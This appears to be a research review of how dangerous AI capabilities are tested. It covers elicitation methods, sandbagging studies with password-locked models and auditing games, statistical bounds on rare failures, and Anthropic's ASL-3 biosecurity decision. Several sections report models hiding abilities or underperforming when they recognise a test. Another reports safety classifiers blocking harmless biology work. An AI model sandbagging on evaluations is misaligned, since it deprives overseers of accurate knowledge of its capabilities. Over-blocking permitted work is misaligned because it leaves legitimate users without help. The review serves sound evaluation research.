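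Naptime changed several things at once. More recent work on stronger models gives separate estimates, and they vary a great deal between tasks.

The effect of tools and scaffolding is the most disputed. *Stop Comparing LLM Agents Without Disclosing the Harness* (2026) reports that Claude Opus 4.5 scored 45.9% on SWE-bench Pro, a test of fixing faults in real software, with a standard scaffold and 55.4% with Anthropic's own coding tool. In *Scaffold Effects on GAIA*, Starace (2026) found that a Claude Opus model's scores on general-assistant questions differed by up to 28 percentage points between scaffolds. But *SWE-Bench Pro V2* (2026), which tested three open-weight models on 642 coding tasks with three scaffolds, found that the choice of scaffold explained 0.3% of the variance in success, compared with 2.7% for the choice of model and 32% for the task.

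These results are compatible if most of the benefit comes from the first few tools. Even the simplest scaffold in *SWE-Bench Pro V2* let the model run commands and see their output, which Meta's 2024 test did not. It is less clear whether scaffolding matters less as models improve. *Beyond the Model* (2026) found that the gains from elaborate scaffolds generally shrink on coding tasks. Starace predicted the same for general-assistant questions, but the experimental data went against this. *Agent Evaluation Reliability* (2026) found that changing the scaffold barely affected the ranking of models on one benchmark but changed it considerably on another. Someone testing for a dangerous skill therefore can't assume that the reassuring coding results apply to that skill.

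*How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation* (McFadyen, Jorgensen and colleagues, 2026) measured the effects of extra computing and repeated attempts separately. It tested six models released between May 2025 and March 2026, using token budgets well above the usual limits. The larger budgets added about 12 points on average on FrontierMath (research-level mathematics) and on Humanity's Last Exam (expert questions from many fields), but only 0.3 points on SWE-bench Pro and on a medical test. Letting the models submit more than one answer added between 6 points (FrontierMath) and 17 points (Humanity's Last Exam), depending on the test.

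Resubmitting answers on Humanity's Last Exam raised the models' scores by 25 points when they learned whether each answer was right, and by 9 when they did not. Hackers often get this feedback free, because an attack on a program either works or fails within seconds, while people trying to grow a virus get it slowly and at some expense. The 9-point gain slightly overstates the benefit to a real user, because a model got credit if any of its answers was right, and a real user would have to know which one to pick.

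AI models perform much better at hacking when they can use more computing. In *Evidence for inference scaling in AI cyber tasks*, published in March 2026, the UK AI Security Institute (AISI) reported that models solved about 8% of its tasks only when it raised the limit from 10 million tokens to 50 million. AISI's *More compute, more capability* found that, with 2.5 million tokens, the best models had an 80% chance of completing hacking tasks that take a skilled person about 2 hours. With 50 million tokens, they had the same chance on tasks that take about 14 hours. AISI's *Measuring AI Agents’ Progress on Multi-Step Cyber Attack Scenarios* found that performance on simulated network attacks rose roughly with the logarithm of the computing used, and did not level off. Each doubling of the budget therefore gives about the same improvement, so there is no obvious budget at which testers should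 stop.

Prompts, worked examples and fine-tuning are easier to compare when researchers know that a model is holding something back. In *Eliciting sandbagged LLM capability via structural interventions on attention-head functional networks*, Niyigaba, Prasad and colleagues (2026) told four open-weight models to answer MMLU questions wrongly, then tried to get correct answers out of them. They wrote the opening words of the model's answer, put five solved questions in the prompt, or fine-tuned the model on correct answers with LoRA, a method that needs relatively little compute. Guessing at random on these questions would score 25%.

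| Model | Told to fail | Answer begun for it | Five examples in prompt | Fine-tuned |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral-24B | 24% | 31% | 16% | 65% |
| Qwen3-32B | 27% | 68% | 73% | 57% |
| GPT-OSS-20B | 47% | 42% | 51% | 60% |
| Llama-3.3-70B | 17% | 28% | 20% | 74% |

Fine-tuning raised every model's score, by 13 to 58 points. Adding examples to the prompt raised Qwen's score by 46 points but lowered Mistral's by 9. A tester who had tried only prompt examples, and only on Mistral, would have concluded that there was no improvement to find.

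### The argument that tests give only lower bounds

Barnett and Thiergart argue that results like Naptime's reflect a permanent limit of behavioural testing, not just a careless test.

1. A test records what a model did with particular prompts, tools and effort.
2. When the model fails, either it lacks the ability or the testers did not bring the ability out.
3. Nobody has a principled way to tell which, because nobody can show that the elicitation was as good as possible.
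4. Better scaffolds, further training and new ways of interacting with a model can turn failures into successes, as Naptime did.
5. A model may also pick up a missing skill from material in its context while it works. One that narrowly fails every part of a dangerous task might still manage the whole.

They conclude that a failed test is not strong evidence that the model lacks the ability, and that more thorough testing of the same kind would not change this.

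The first two premises are hard to dispute. The fourth is true, but Naptime is an extreme example, since few testers today would forbid a model to reason. The fifth describes something that could happen, but Barnett and Thiergart give no case in which a model gained a dangerous skill this way. The argument depends mostly on the third premise, which shows that testing cannot prove an ability absent, but not that a failure after months of varied and expensive testing is no stronger evidence than a failure after an afternoon. Regulators make most decisions about other technologies without proof of this kind.

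### Do testers only have to beat the attackers?

Barnett and Thiergart accept in principle the main reply that, for misuse, testers need only get more from the model than attackers could. In *What Makes an Evaluation Useful?*, Gekker, Segal and colleagues (2025) similarly propose setting danger thresholds by comparison with what attackers can already do.

The reply works best for a model that stays on its developer's computers and an attacker with little money or skill. The developer keeps the advantages that attackers lack, and it can test again when someone invents a better scaffold. Even here, testers can lose their advantage by spending too little. AISI's hacking runs with 50 million tokens cost about $10 each on average and never more than $60, which plenty of amateurs could afford. A tester who stops at 2.5 million tokens gives the model less than those amateurs would. Gekker and colleagues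 point out that testers may also handicap a model by cutting off internet access so that it can't look up the solution, although real attackers are usually online.

If a developer publishes a model's weights, attackers can do everything the testers did, and they have more time. Naptime appeared two months after Meta's test, and someone who had downloaded a model in the meantime could have applied the new method to it. Testers of an open-weight model would have to outdo both today's attackers and those of the next few years, who will have techniques that do not exist yet. To do that, they would need something close to an upper bound on what the model can do.

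Theft has the same effect without the developer's consent. The thief can fine-tune the model and remove its refusals, which only the testers could do before. Barnett and Thiergart cite experts who believe that a determined state could steal the weights of frontier models. A developer's claim that its model is safe from misuse therefore depends partly on the company's computer security, which a capability test does not measure.

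Well-funded states are a problem even if they steal nothing. AISI made five attempts at each hacking task, but at $10 a run, a state could make 100,000 attempts for a million dollars. Five attempts also leave some sampling error. Outsiders don't know how good a state's specialists are, because that is secret. Barnett and Thiergart concede that a state may have little use for a model that is no better than its own staff. That is less true if the model makes attacks cheap enough to run on thousands of targets, even if a human expert would do each one better.

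The reply does not help with systems that act on their own, because they aren't limited by a human attacker's skill and might sandbag. Testers usually counter sandbagging by fine-tuning the model, but Barnett and Thiergart point out that testers cannot train a model on examples they don't have, such as a type of attack that no human has thought of. This is slightly less of a problem for hacking than for most capabilities, because a computer can check whether an attack worked. Testers can then reward success without knowing in advance how to achieve it, provided the model sometimes succeeds.

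### Hiding an ability to see whether testers find it

How much a failed test should reassure people depends on how likely the testers were to find the ability if it was there. Call that probability r. Suppose there was a 50% chance, before the test, that the model had the ability. If the model fails the test, the probability that it has the ability falls to (1 − r)/(2 − r), which is 33% if r is 0.5, 9% if r is 0.9 and 1% if r is 0.99. Researchers can estimate r by hiding an ability in a model and measuring how often testers find it.

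Greenblatt, Roger and colleagues (2024), in *Stress-Testing Capability Elicitation With Password-Locked Models*, trained models to perform well when the prompt contained a password and to imitate a much weaker model when it did not. They then tried to recover the hidden ability without using the password. For tasks with long answers, such as programming, fine-tuning on a single good example was often enough to recover most of it, but multiple-choice questions took a few hundred examples. Reinforcement learning, which needs only a way to tell right answers from wrong ones, was less reliable. It failed when the locked model almost never produced a good answer to reward.

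When the examples came from a weak model, the locked model often stayed well below its true ability, however many examples it saw. Greenblatt and colleagues noted that this problem weakened Anthropic's tests of Claude 3 for weapons and hacking skills, because Anthropic had fine-tuned the model on examples from an earlier Claude.

Those researchers knew which models had hidden abilities. In *Auditing Games for Sandbagging*, Taylor, Black and colleagues (2025) tested whether a team could identify such models without being told. One team prepared five models, two with hidden abilities and three without, and gave some of them odd behaviors as decoys. A second team had 160 person-hours to read transcripts, try prompts and examine the models' internal activity. It classified one of the five models correctly. With another 80 hours and permission to train the models, it classified two correctly.

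Fine-tuning on one correct example per task recovered the hidden performance in both models, though the researchers established this for one of them only afterwards, because the team had run out of time to train on tasks that used tools. The gains were hard to interpret because fine-tuning can teach a model new abilities as well as reveal hidden ones. An ordinary model with nothing to hide improved by 10 points on one test. The model that the team missed was hiding 13 points of ability on hacking problems, but a single example raised its score by about 36 points. Whether a gain was taught or revealed hardly matters to a developer worried about misuse, since an attacker who can fine-tune the model gets the higher score either way, but it matters a lot to anyone trying to find out whether a model is deceiving its testers.

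Later results are more uneven. Niyigaba and colleagues tested two password-locked models and found that five examples in the prompt brought accuracy to 58% and 51%, while full fine-tuning, which usually works better, reached only 28% and 18%. Their own method, which adjusts the parts of the network whose activity changes most when a model is told to fail, reached 52% on both. The method in *Reference-Grafting Matches Fine-Tuning at Eliciting Sandbagged Capabilities* (2026) also intervenes inside the network. It recovered 90–101% of a planted ability on new questions but was fragile on a general reasoning model.

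There is no single value of r, so a tester can't take one from these papers. The planted abilities are also artificial. A password lock is simple and may be easier to undo than whatever hides an ability in an ordinary model. Greenblatt and colleagues found that small models locked from the start of training needed two to four times as many examples to unlock as those locked afterwards. The experiments cover only abilities that the right prompt could release. They don't show what a model could do with a debugger and 50 million tokens, and the lack of these was most of the problem in 2024.

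### What a standard for adequate elicitation would contain

No test can show that elicitation was perfect, but a standard could show how hard the testers tried and whether trying harder was still paying off. The research above supports at least these requirements:

- **A curve instead of a score.** Testers would report results at several budgets, along with limits on tokens, attempts, time and money. AISI treats a score that is still rising when the test stops as a lower bound, and is trying to define a "minimum informative budget", beyond which more computing no longer lets a model solve new tasks.
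- **More than one scaffold.** *Agent Evaluation Reliability* recommends this for tests of the underlying model, with a report of how far the conclusions change. At least one scaffold should give the model the tools that an attacker would have.
- **Fine-tuning on the task itself.** Testers would use a version without refusals and say where their examples came from. In the audit by Taylor and colleagues, training a model not to refuse did not recover the hidden abilities, and training on other tasks worked for one model but not the other.
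- **A trial on planted abilities.** The testers would apply their methods to a similar model with a known hidden skill, and publish how much they recovered and how often they raised false alarms.
- **A check of the failures.** In *SWE-Bench Pro V2*, 13 runs failed because the model and the grader were using different versions of a program. Someone has to read enough failed runs to find errors like this, and enough successful ones to find shortcuts.
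- **A named attacker and an expiry date.** The report would say whose skill and budget the testers tried to exceed, and which new methods would require another test.

Most of this is affordable for one model and one type of harm, but repeating it across hundreds of tasks and every new release is expensive. AISI is therefore looking for ways to predict the results of expensive runs from cheap ones. To learn how often a gap as large as Naptime's occurs, researchers could repeat the original safety tests on older models whose weights are still public, using the best current methods, and publish both scores. If the second score is rarely much higher, developers have some grounds for trusting a careful negative result, but if it often is, they should add a large margin to every score they report.

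## How many failed attempts show that a capability is absent

Even with good elicitation, testers have to decide how many times to let the model try. A model's answers usually vary between attempts, so it may fail a task several times by chance and then complete it. *When Can We Conclude a Dangerous Capability is Absent?* (Bukkapatnam and Karuturi, 2026) applies standard statistics to this problem.

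Testers replace "the model cannot do this" with a claim they can check, which is that the model's true success rate, p, is below a threshold, p0. They run n trials, each an independent attempt at the task, and count k successes. They then calculate how likely k or fewer successes would be if the true rate were p0. If that probability is 5% or less, they conclude with 95% confidence that p is below p0. This method would wrongly clear a model at or above the threshold at most one time in twenty. It does not follow that this model has a 95% chance of lacking the capability, because that chance also depends on how likely the capability was before the test.

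### The arithmetic of zero successes

A single trial fails with probability 1 − p, so n independent trials all fail with probability (1 − p)^n. Among the rates that testers want to rule out, p0 is the one most likely to produce an unbroken run of failures. They therefore need (1 − p0)^n ≤ 0.05, which gives

n ≥ ln(0.05) / ln(1 − p0).

| Threshold p0 | Failures needed, with no successes | Chance that a model at p0 fails all of 100 trials |
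|---|---|---|
| 10% | 29 | under 0.01% |
| 1% | 299 | 37% |
| 0.1% | 2,995 | 90% |
| 0.01% | 29,956 | 99% |

For small thresholds, the formula is close to n = 3/p0, so if a model fails all n trials, the upper bound on its success rate is about 3/n. A model that succeeds on average once in 1,000 attempts would fail all 100 trials of a test about 90% of the time. If its users made a million attempts, they would succeed about 1,000 times.

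Researchers can easily mistake a lack of trials for a finding. *Explanatory Engagement Under Rare Anomalous Failure* (2026) tested how models react when a tool occasionally breaks. At the three lowest failure rates, the tool never broke in any of 90 sets of up to 50 trials, and the empty results looked exactly like the collapse in behaviour that the researchers had predicted. The usual error bars don't show the uncertainty either, because the standard formula gives an error of zero when there are no successes. *Don't Use the CLT in LLM Evals* (Bowyer et al., 2025) found that such formulas usually understate the uncertainty badly in tests with fewer than a few hundred data points.

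A test also needs power, the chance of clearing a model whose true success rate is below the threshold. With p0 at 1% and 299 trials, a model with a true rate of 0.1% has a 74% chance of failing every trial and being cleared. A model with a true rate of 0.5% is also below the threshold but has only a 22% chance. Testers can increase power by running more trials and allowing a success or two. With 473 trials, for example, they can accept one success at the same confidence, and the power for the 0.1% model rises to 92%.

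### Stopping early and testing several capabilities

Sequential testing saves trials by checking the results as they arrive. In the sequential probability ratio test, testers choose a rate p1 they consider safe. After each trial, they calculate how much more probable the results so far are under p1 than under p0. They declare the capability absent if this ratio gets high enough, and stop without clearing the model if it gets low enough. Bukkapatnam and Karuturi report that the test takes up to 40% fewer trials on average when the capability is truly absent.

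Suppose p0 is 1%, p1 is 0.1%, and the testers want 95% confidence and 90% power. Each failure multiplies the likelihood ratio by about 1.009, each success divides it by ten, and the testers declare the capability absent when the ratio reaches 18. If the model never succeeds, this takes 320 trials, about a third fewer than the 473 above. One success before then raises the total to 575 trials. Any stopping rule needs at least 299 trials to declare the capability absent at this threshold and confidence, because a model that succeeds 1% of the time would fail every trial of a shorter test more than 5% of the time.

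Testers have to fix the stopping rule in advance. *Agent Behavioral Contracts II* (2026) notes that the guarantee fails if a team watches the results and stops when they look good. A developer that restarted its count after every success would eventually get 299 failures in a row, even from a model whose success rate was well above the threshold. *Knowing When to Stop* (2026) describes early stopping as most dangerous in capability detection, where rare successes matter most. Its software therefore delays stopping when a model's estimated success rate is below 1%.

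The more capabilities a developer tests for, the more likely it is to wrongly clear at least one by chance. If a model sits exactly at the threshold on ten unrelated capabilities, testing each at 95% confidence gives a 40% chance of such an error. The Bonferroni correction divides the permitted 5% error by ten, which raises the number of failures required for each capability from 299 to 528 when p0 = 1%. Bukkapatnam and Karuturi also use the Simes correction, which applies looser limits to the weaker results. Neither correction is necessary if the developer claims only that the model has none of the ten capabilities. All ten tests must then clear the model, and the chance of that is at most 5% if even one capability is present.

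### Existing tests are large enough only for common failures

Bukkapatnam and Karuturi applied their method to published data and found that several widely cited evaluations that reported a capability was absent were too small to support the thresholds that the accompanying policy claims implied. Kaur (2026), in *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove*, did similar calculations for eight public test suites, most of which measure how often a model produces harmful text. That rate depends on the model's refusals as well as its abilities.

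Seven of the eight benchmarks have at least the 299 prompts needed for a 1% threshold, but the largest has 2,100, too few for 0.1%. A clean result on AdvBench, a set of 520 harmful requests, puts the rate below 0.57%. A model that produced harmful text once in 1,000 prompts would still get a clean result 59% of the time. Kaur thinks such tests still have value because a clean result is substantial evidence when the harm would be common. Testing for the rarest harms would take hundreds of thousands of prompts, and Kaur thinks evidence of safety from those harms has to come from something other than larger benchmarks.

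### What more trials cannot repair

The formulas assume independent trials, but test writers often produce many prompts from one template, and a model that refuses one version will probably refuse the others. The standard adjustment divides the number of trials by 1 + (m − 1)ρ, where m is the number of prompts per template and ρ is the correlation between their results. With 25 prompts per template and a correlation of 0.1, 299 trials provide about as much evidence as 88 independent ones. *HiBayES* (2025) warns that ignoring such correlations leads to overstated claims. Kaur would count a hundred prompts from an expert as one trial if the expert adapted each prompt to the last reply.

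Counting prompts instead of responses can obscure how often a model gives harmful responses. Anthropic's model card for Claude 2 reported that 4 of 328 prompts produced a response more harmful than a fixed refusal. Anthropic had sampled five responses to each prompt but did not report how many of the 1,640 responses were more harmful than the refusal. Kaur points out that users receive responses, so the published figure does not give the rate that matters to them.

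The tasks may also fail to represent real use. A clean result puts an upper limit on the failure rate only for tasks like those in the test, unless testers can justify applying it to others. Kaur compared two benchmarks with 9,089 real user queries and found that the benchmark prompts resembled one another about three times as closely as they resembled the queries. This mismatch matters less for catastrophic misuse, because attackers don't write like ordinary users either. Kaur knows of no large public collection of real attacks to compare with the benchmarks. *Certifying Capabilities from Finite Tests*, by Wu, Sima and Szpankowski, examines when a limited set of tests can support a claim about a whole family of tasks. In one of the paper's settings, the number of tests required depends on how much the environments differ from one another.

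Running more trials does not correct for weak elicitation either. Running Meta's 2024 prompt 10,000 times would only have given testers a more precise estimate of GPT-4 Turbo's success rate with that prompt. Kaur uses a positive control, which is a trial of the procedure on a model known to have the capability, to work out how strongly a failure suggests that the capability is absent. Suppose a team of attackers succeeds against 90% of capable models and wrongly reports success against 10% of incapable ones. One failed campaign then cuts the odds that the model is capable by a factor of nine. With a fixed set of prompts, testers would need about 4,400 results without harm to shift the odds by the same factor towards a harm rate of 0.05% rather than 0.1%. The team's failure is weaker evidence if the model recognises the test and underperforms, since the control model may not have done so.

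### Forecasting failures too rare to observe

A test of 1,000 prompts will probably miss a prompt that turns up once in 100,000, but the worst prompts in the test may indicate how bad the rarer ones are. *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors* (Jones, Tong and colleagues, 2025) measures each prompt's elicitation probability, the chance that a response to it shows the unwanted behaviour. A prompt that has never produced the behaviour can still have a probability of one in a million. Researchers with access to the model's output probabilities can calculate the chance of a particular harmful sentence without waiting for the model to write it.

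The method converts each probability p into a score, ψ = −ln(−ln p). Extreme value theory, the statistics of maximum values, suggests that for high scores, the logarithm of the share of prompts scoring above ψ falls roughly in a straight line as ψ rises. Jones and colleagues fit this line to the ten highest scores and extend it to rarer prompts. If the tenth-worst of 1,000 prompts has a probability of 10^−6 and the worst has 10^−4, the exponent shrinks by a third when rarity increases tenfold. At that rate, the worst of 100,000 prompts would have a probability of about 10^−1.8, or one in 60.

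When Jones and colleagues used 900 prompts to forecast the worst result from 90,000, 86% of their misuse forecasts were within a factor of ten of the true value. Over a wider range of test sizes, 72% were that close, and 34% were too low, compared with 72% that were too low under a simpler method. The average error over the wider range was 1.7 orders of magnitude, so the other 28% of forecasts must have been off by at least 3.5 orders of magnitude on average, a factor of about 3,000. A developer could treat a high forecast as a warning, but relying on a low one would be risky.

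The forecasts also assume that later prompts come from the same source as the test prompts, but attackers adapt their prompts. Small changes in wording can greatly change the chance of a harmful answer. Angell, Singhal and colleagues (2026), in *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions*, asked Phi-4, a small open-weight model, how to spread xenophobic attitudes, and estimated the chance of a harmful answer at about one in a million. For one paraphrase of the question, it was 19%. They also gave Llama-3.1-8B 313 harmful requests. The model's single most likely response was harmful for 1.6% of the requests, but when they sampled 10,000 responses to each request, 74% of the requests produced at least one harmful response.

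Angell and colleagues avoid taking so many samples by altering the model's internal activity to make harmful answers common, then weighting each answer by how likely the original model was to give it. This matches brute-force estimates with 10 to 20 times fewer samples, but it requires access to the model's weights. Eshra, Al-Lawati and colleagues (2026), in *Quantifying Behavioral Tails in Black-Box Language Models*, need only the model's responses. They find, for example, the most severe tenth of cases, then the most severe tenth of cases like those, and multiply the fractions. They caution that the resulting probabilities apply to their artificial prompts, not to real use.

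These three studies mostly concern what a model tends to say in a single response. They don't establish that the same methods work for long tasks that a model fails because it lacks the skill. Researchers could test this with cheap hacking exercises, by using 1,000 attempts to forecast the success rate on rare kinds of task and then running 100,000 to check the forecast.

### Who should choose the threshold

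Lowering p0 from 1% to 0.1% makes a test ten times as long, so the threshold can determine whether a developer can clear its model at all. The best basis for the threshold is the number of attempts an attacker could make. To be 95% confident that an attacker with N independent attempts has at most a 5% chance of succeeding at least once, testers need about 58N trials with no successes. If a group has enough material for ten attempts at growing a virus, testers need 585 trials. If a state could afford 100,000 hacking runs, they need 5.8 million, which would cost about $58 million at AISI's cost of $10 per run. For attacks that are cheap to repeat, a developer will usually need other evidence, such as proof that its safeguards would detect and stop the attempts.

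Setting p0 requires two judgements. How much risk of a catastrophe is acceptable is a political question, and a regulator should answer it because the public bears the risk. Specialists in the threat should then translate that answer into a success rate on a particular task. *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025), from Google DeepMind, warns that capability thresholds can be fairly abstract and that turning them into tests takes an enormous amount of threat modelling. The developer can run the trials but should not choose p0, because a looser threshold makes the test cheaper and the release earlier. Whoever chooses p0 should do so before the first trial.

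Kaur suggests making the political judgement explicit by comparing the harm from releasing a dangerous model with the harm from an unnecessary delay. If the first is a hundred times greater, and the model had an even chance of being dangerous before the test, the evidence has to shift the odds by a factor of 100. Shifting them that far from a harm rate of 1% towards one of 0.5% would take 915 trials with no harmful result, or about 92,000 if both rates were a hundred times lower. The sizes of the two harms and the starting odds would be rough guesses when the danger has never materialised, but a regulator would at least have to state them. Developers could already publish the number of trials, the number of successes and the upper bound these imply for the success rate. In a preliminary review of nine public reports on frontier models, Kaur found only one harm measure with exact figures for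 both trials and harmful results.

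## Claude models and biological weapons: decisions made without a clear answer

In May 2025 Anthropic released Claude Opus 4 with stronger safeguards than any of its earlier models had. The company's tests of whether Opus 4 could help someone make a biological weapon had given mixed results. Anthropic said it had "not yet determined" whether the model needed the safeguards, and was applying them because it could not clearly rule out the need for them.

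The safeguards belong to AI Safety Level 3 (ASL-3) of the company's Responsible Scaling Policy. Anthropic's *System Card* (2025) for Opus 4 and a less capable model, Claude Sonnet 4, defines the threshold as the ability to significantly help people with basic technical backgrounds, such as an undergraduate science degree, to make or obtain chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons and use them. This help is measured against what people could do with the tools of 2023. The policy requires ASL-3 for any model that reaches the threshold or that Anthropic has not shown to be sufficiently far below it.

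Under ASL-3, separate AI classifiers scan prompts and answers in real time and block a narrow class of weapons-related material. Anthropic also rewards outsiders who find ways around the classifiers, and it uses more than 100 security controls to make the model's weights harder to steal.

### The evidence on Opus 4

Anthropic uses two kinds of test. A dangerous model should pass a rule-out test. A rule-in test is harder to pass, and passing it suggests that the model has crossed the threshold. Most of the tests are rule-out tests, because rule-in tests usually need human participants and are much harder to run.

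| Test | Anthropic's cut-offs | Opus 4 | Sonnet 4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Written weapons plans: score relative to an internet-only group | Acceptable up to 2.8×; significant extra risk from 5× | 2.53× | 1.70× |
| First long virology task, done by the model | Below 50% rules out; above 80% rules in | 83% | 55% |
| Second long virology task | Same | 72% | 64% |
| Weapons knowledge: questions answered better than experts | 27 of 33 | 17 | 17 |
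| Virology Capabilities Test: troubleshooting lab work | Expert average, 22.1% | Above | Above |
| LAB-Bench: four sets of questions on lab research | Human level on all four | Three of four | Approaching human level |

The planning trial was the closest to the threat model. Groups of 8 to 10 people had up to two days to write a full plan for acquiring a biological weapon. One group had only the internet, while the others also had a version of Claude without safeguards. Graders from the consultancy Deloitte marked the plans against a detailed rubric. The average score was 25% with the internet alone, 42% with Sonnet 4 and 63% with Opus 4. All the participants made critical errors.

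Opus 4's ratio of 2.53 was below the 2.8 that Anthropic considered acceptable, but Anthropic judged it too close to rule out the need for ASL-3. That was sensible for such a small trial. The scores had margins of 13 percentage points either way. If those are standard deviations across nine people per group, the 95% interval for the ratio runs from about 1.7 to 3.6. If they are 95% intervals for the averages, the ratio's interval is wider.

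The upper cut-off is harder to defend. Five times a 25% baseline is 125%, as Ho and Berg (2025) pointed out in *Do the biorisk evaluations of AI labs actually measure the risk*, an analysis for Epoch AI. Anthropic's alternative criterion, a raw gain of 80 percentage points, would have required a score of 105%. Unless the rubric allowed scores above 100%, no model could have met either criterion, however dangerous it was.

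Deloitte's biosecurity staff also spent three days questioning the models about weapons development. They had no cut-off to apply, so they wrote a report. They found that Opus 4 substantially increased the risk at some stages of acquiring a weapon but still made errors that would have stopped many real attackers. On the knowledge questions, however, Opus 4 beat the experts on 17 of 33, one fewer than the older Claude Sonnet 3.7. Anthropic put little weight on this result because human graders had marked the answers inconsistently.

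The tests therefore disagreed, and the system card gives no rule for combining them. This mattered for Sonnet 4, which fell in the middle zone on both virology tasks. Anthropic's scheme called for further evaluation in that zone, but the company released the model under the older ASL-2 standard. Anthropic cited the model's lower uplift in the planning trial and Deloitte's view that Sonnet 4 performed much like its predecessor. The trial had used an earlier version of Sonnet 4 that was probably less capable than the released one.

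### Acting on "cannot rule out", and what it costs

The argument for the rule is that one possible mistake is much more harmful than the other. Unnecessary safeguards cost Anthropic money and frustrate some biologists, while missing safeguards could contribute to a pandemic. Since tests mostly give lower bounds on what a model can do, a developer that waited for proof of danger might get it only after release. Anthropic also acted early so that it could develop and refine the protections before it needed them. It could remove them later if further tests showed that the model did not require them.

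The disadvantage is that the rule triggers safeguards without establishing danger, so the activation of ASL-3 does not prove that Opus 4 could help a terrorist. A bad test can trigger the safeguards as easily as an alarming result, since both leave the developer unable to rule out the danger.

The question was still unsettled sixteen months later, in September 2026, when Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Mythos 5.1 called it "difficult to say with full confidence" whether a model passes a very similar threshold. Its executive summary drops most of this doubt and judges that Mythos 5.1 has the capability, so the precaution now reads like a finding. If each new model is more capable than the last, a developer that requires proof a model lacks the capability before removing a safeguard may never remove it.

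The safeguards also hinder legitimate users. Anthropic acknowledged in 2025 that its classifiers might sometimes block harmless requests. *Anthropic loosens Claude Fable 5's biology safeguards* (Constantin, 2026) reports that in August 2026 the company cut biology blocks on a later model, Claude Fable 5, by about 85% to reduce such errors. The safeguards still blocked work with both peaceful and harmful uses, such as virology and toxicology. A cut that large suggests that most of the earlier blocks were on requests that Anthropic later found acceptable.

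### What the tests measured

Steph Batalis, a biochemist who writes about AI and biology, recommends reading AI evaluations as scientists read papers. In *What Did We Actually Measure?*, Batalis (2026) asks what the experimenters measured and what claims that supports. If a model can find errors planted in published laboratory protocols, that is direct evidence only that it can find planted errors. It may or may not be able to help a user work out why a real experiment failed.

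Anthropic's planning trial measured how highly specialists rated written plans. It is evidence that Opus 4 helped people write better plans, but not that anyone could have carried them out. Anthropic agreed that such trials are much weaker proxies than real-world tests, and wrote that it was unsure how uplift on a test translates into uplift in the world.

Ho and Berg examined the biological tests of eight AI companies. Automatically graded questions made up about 40% of Anthropic's tests, 50% of OpenAI's and 80% of Google DeepMind's, and models had saturated most of the public question sets. Ho and Berg considered the Virology Capabilities Test the most informative common test because its questions cover practical problems whose answers are hard to find online. They had less confidence in the part of LAB-Bench that uses public protocols with planted errors, since a real attacker could look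 up the correct version. Like Righetti, they thought a low score on such tests was reassuring but that a high score was ambiguous.

Ho and Berg also described two objections from sceptics that the tests did not fully address. One concerns tacit knowledge, especially the physical skill acquired through laboratory work, and the other concerns access to a well-equipped laboratory, which is expensive and hard to set up without attracting attention. They thought both objections had some force but were unsure how much. They did not find strong evidence that models could enable amateurs to make biological weapons, but they considered Anthropic largely justified in activating ASL-3. These conclusions are compatible because the rule requires only that the danger remain plausible.

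Stein-Perlman (2025) made a harsher criticism in *AI companies’ eval reports mostly don’t support their claims*, arguing that developers published results without explaining why those results implied safety. OpenAI stated that its models were "on the cusp" of meaningfully helping novices make known biological threats, but not what result would show that they could. OpenAI's o3 model had matched or beaten experts on three of the company's four biology tests. Google DeepMind gave six multiple-choice results for Gemini 2.5 Pro without human scores for comparison. Stein-Perlman called Anthropic's cut-offs for the planning trial and the knowledge questions absurd, and noted that being weaker than Opus 4 did not make Sonnet 4 safe.

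One reader replied that very high cut-offs are defensible because current tests do not require the long memory and continual learning that real work does. If so, that is a reason to distrust the tests altogether. The criticism matters most for models that companies released without extra safeguards. Those companies should explain why expert-level scores are compatible with safety, whereas a company that adds safeguards only has to explain why it is unsure.

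Some secrecy is reasonable, since a detailed rubric for grading weapons plans could help an attacker. But Ho and Berg noted that companies also withheld facts that seem harmless, such as the range of possible scores. Anthropic had published enough about its ten biological tests of Opus 4 for people to criticise them, but Ho and Berg found no published information on whether xAI, Mistral, Alibaba or DeepSeek had tested for biological risk at all.

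### Novices with and without AI

Experiments that compare people with and without AI come closer to measuring what the threshold describes. Anthropic's *Why do we take LLMs seriously as a potential source of biorisk?* (2025) describes a 2024 laboratory pilot in which eight people followed basic protocols, some with Claude and some with only the internet. Anthropic saw no sign of uplift, but everyone did surprisingly well, including the internet-only group. It took this as a hint that tacit knowledge might be less of a barrier than many had suggested, but acknowledged that the study was tiny and the protocols fairly simple.

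Much stronger evidence of uplift comes from problems that people can solve at a desk. *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* (2026) gave novices written and coding problems, with or without AI models. Those with models had 4.16 times the odds of a correct answer (95% interval 2.63 to 6.87). Accuracy was about 5% without models and just over 17% with them. On the Virology Capabilities Test, novices with models averaged 28%, while those with only the internet averaged 5%.

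The exception was a long virology exercise, on which novices scored 53% with AI and 58% without it. The researchers suspected this was because everyone had received the key scientific paper, so nobody needed help finding it. If they are right, part of the uplift on other tasks may come from faster access to the literature.

*Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (2026) reports the 153-person laboratory trial mentioned at the start, in which 77 people had AI models and 76 had only the internet. The main outcome, which the researchers registered in advance, was completing three stages of laboratory work: growing cells, assembling DNA and producing a virus. Four people with AI succeeded (5.2%), and five without it (6.6%). The success rate with AI was 0.79 times the rate without it, with a 95% interval of 0.24 to 2.62.

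The interval is compatible with AI cutting the success rate by three quarters or multiplying it by 2.6. For results like this, *Evaluating Human-AI Safety* recommends equivalence testing, which checks whether the data exclude an effect large enough to matter. The paper gives a fivefold uplift as an example, which this trial excludes for the work it tested, but the trial cannot exclude a doubling. By a rough calculation, a trial of this size would miss a true rise from 6.6% to 13.2% more than half the time.

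The results for individual tasks were slightly more favourable to AI. People with AI had higher success rates on four of the five tasks, though no difference was statistically significant. Among those who stayed for the whole study, 80% of the AI group and 63% of the internet group succeeded at growing cells (P = 0.025). This may be a real effect, but it is one of several comparisons, and leaving out people who quit weakens the benefit of random assignment.

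The trial is useful evidence about the May 2025 decision because it used models from about the same time as Opus 4. It suggests that ASL-3 may not have been necessary to stop novices from succeeding in the laboratory, although nobody knew that when Anthropic decided. It is much weaker evidence about current models, because by December 2026 the tested models were about eighteen months old and Anthropic had since announced four versions of its more capable Mythos model.

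### Why written and laboratory results can diverge

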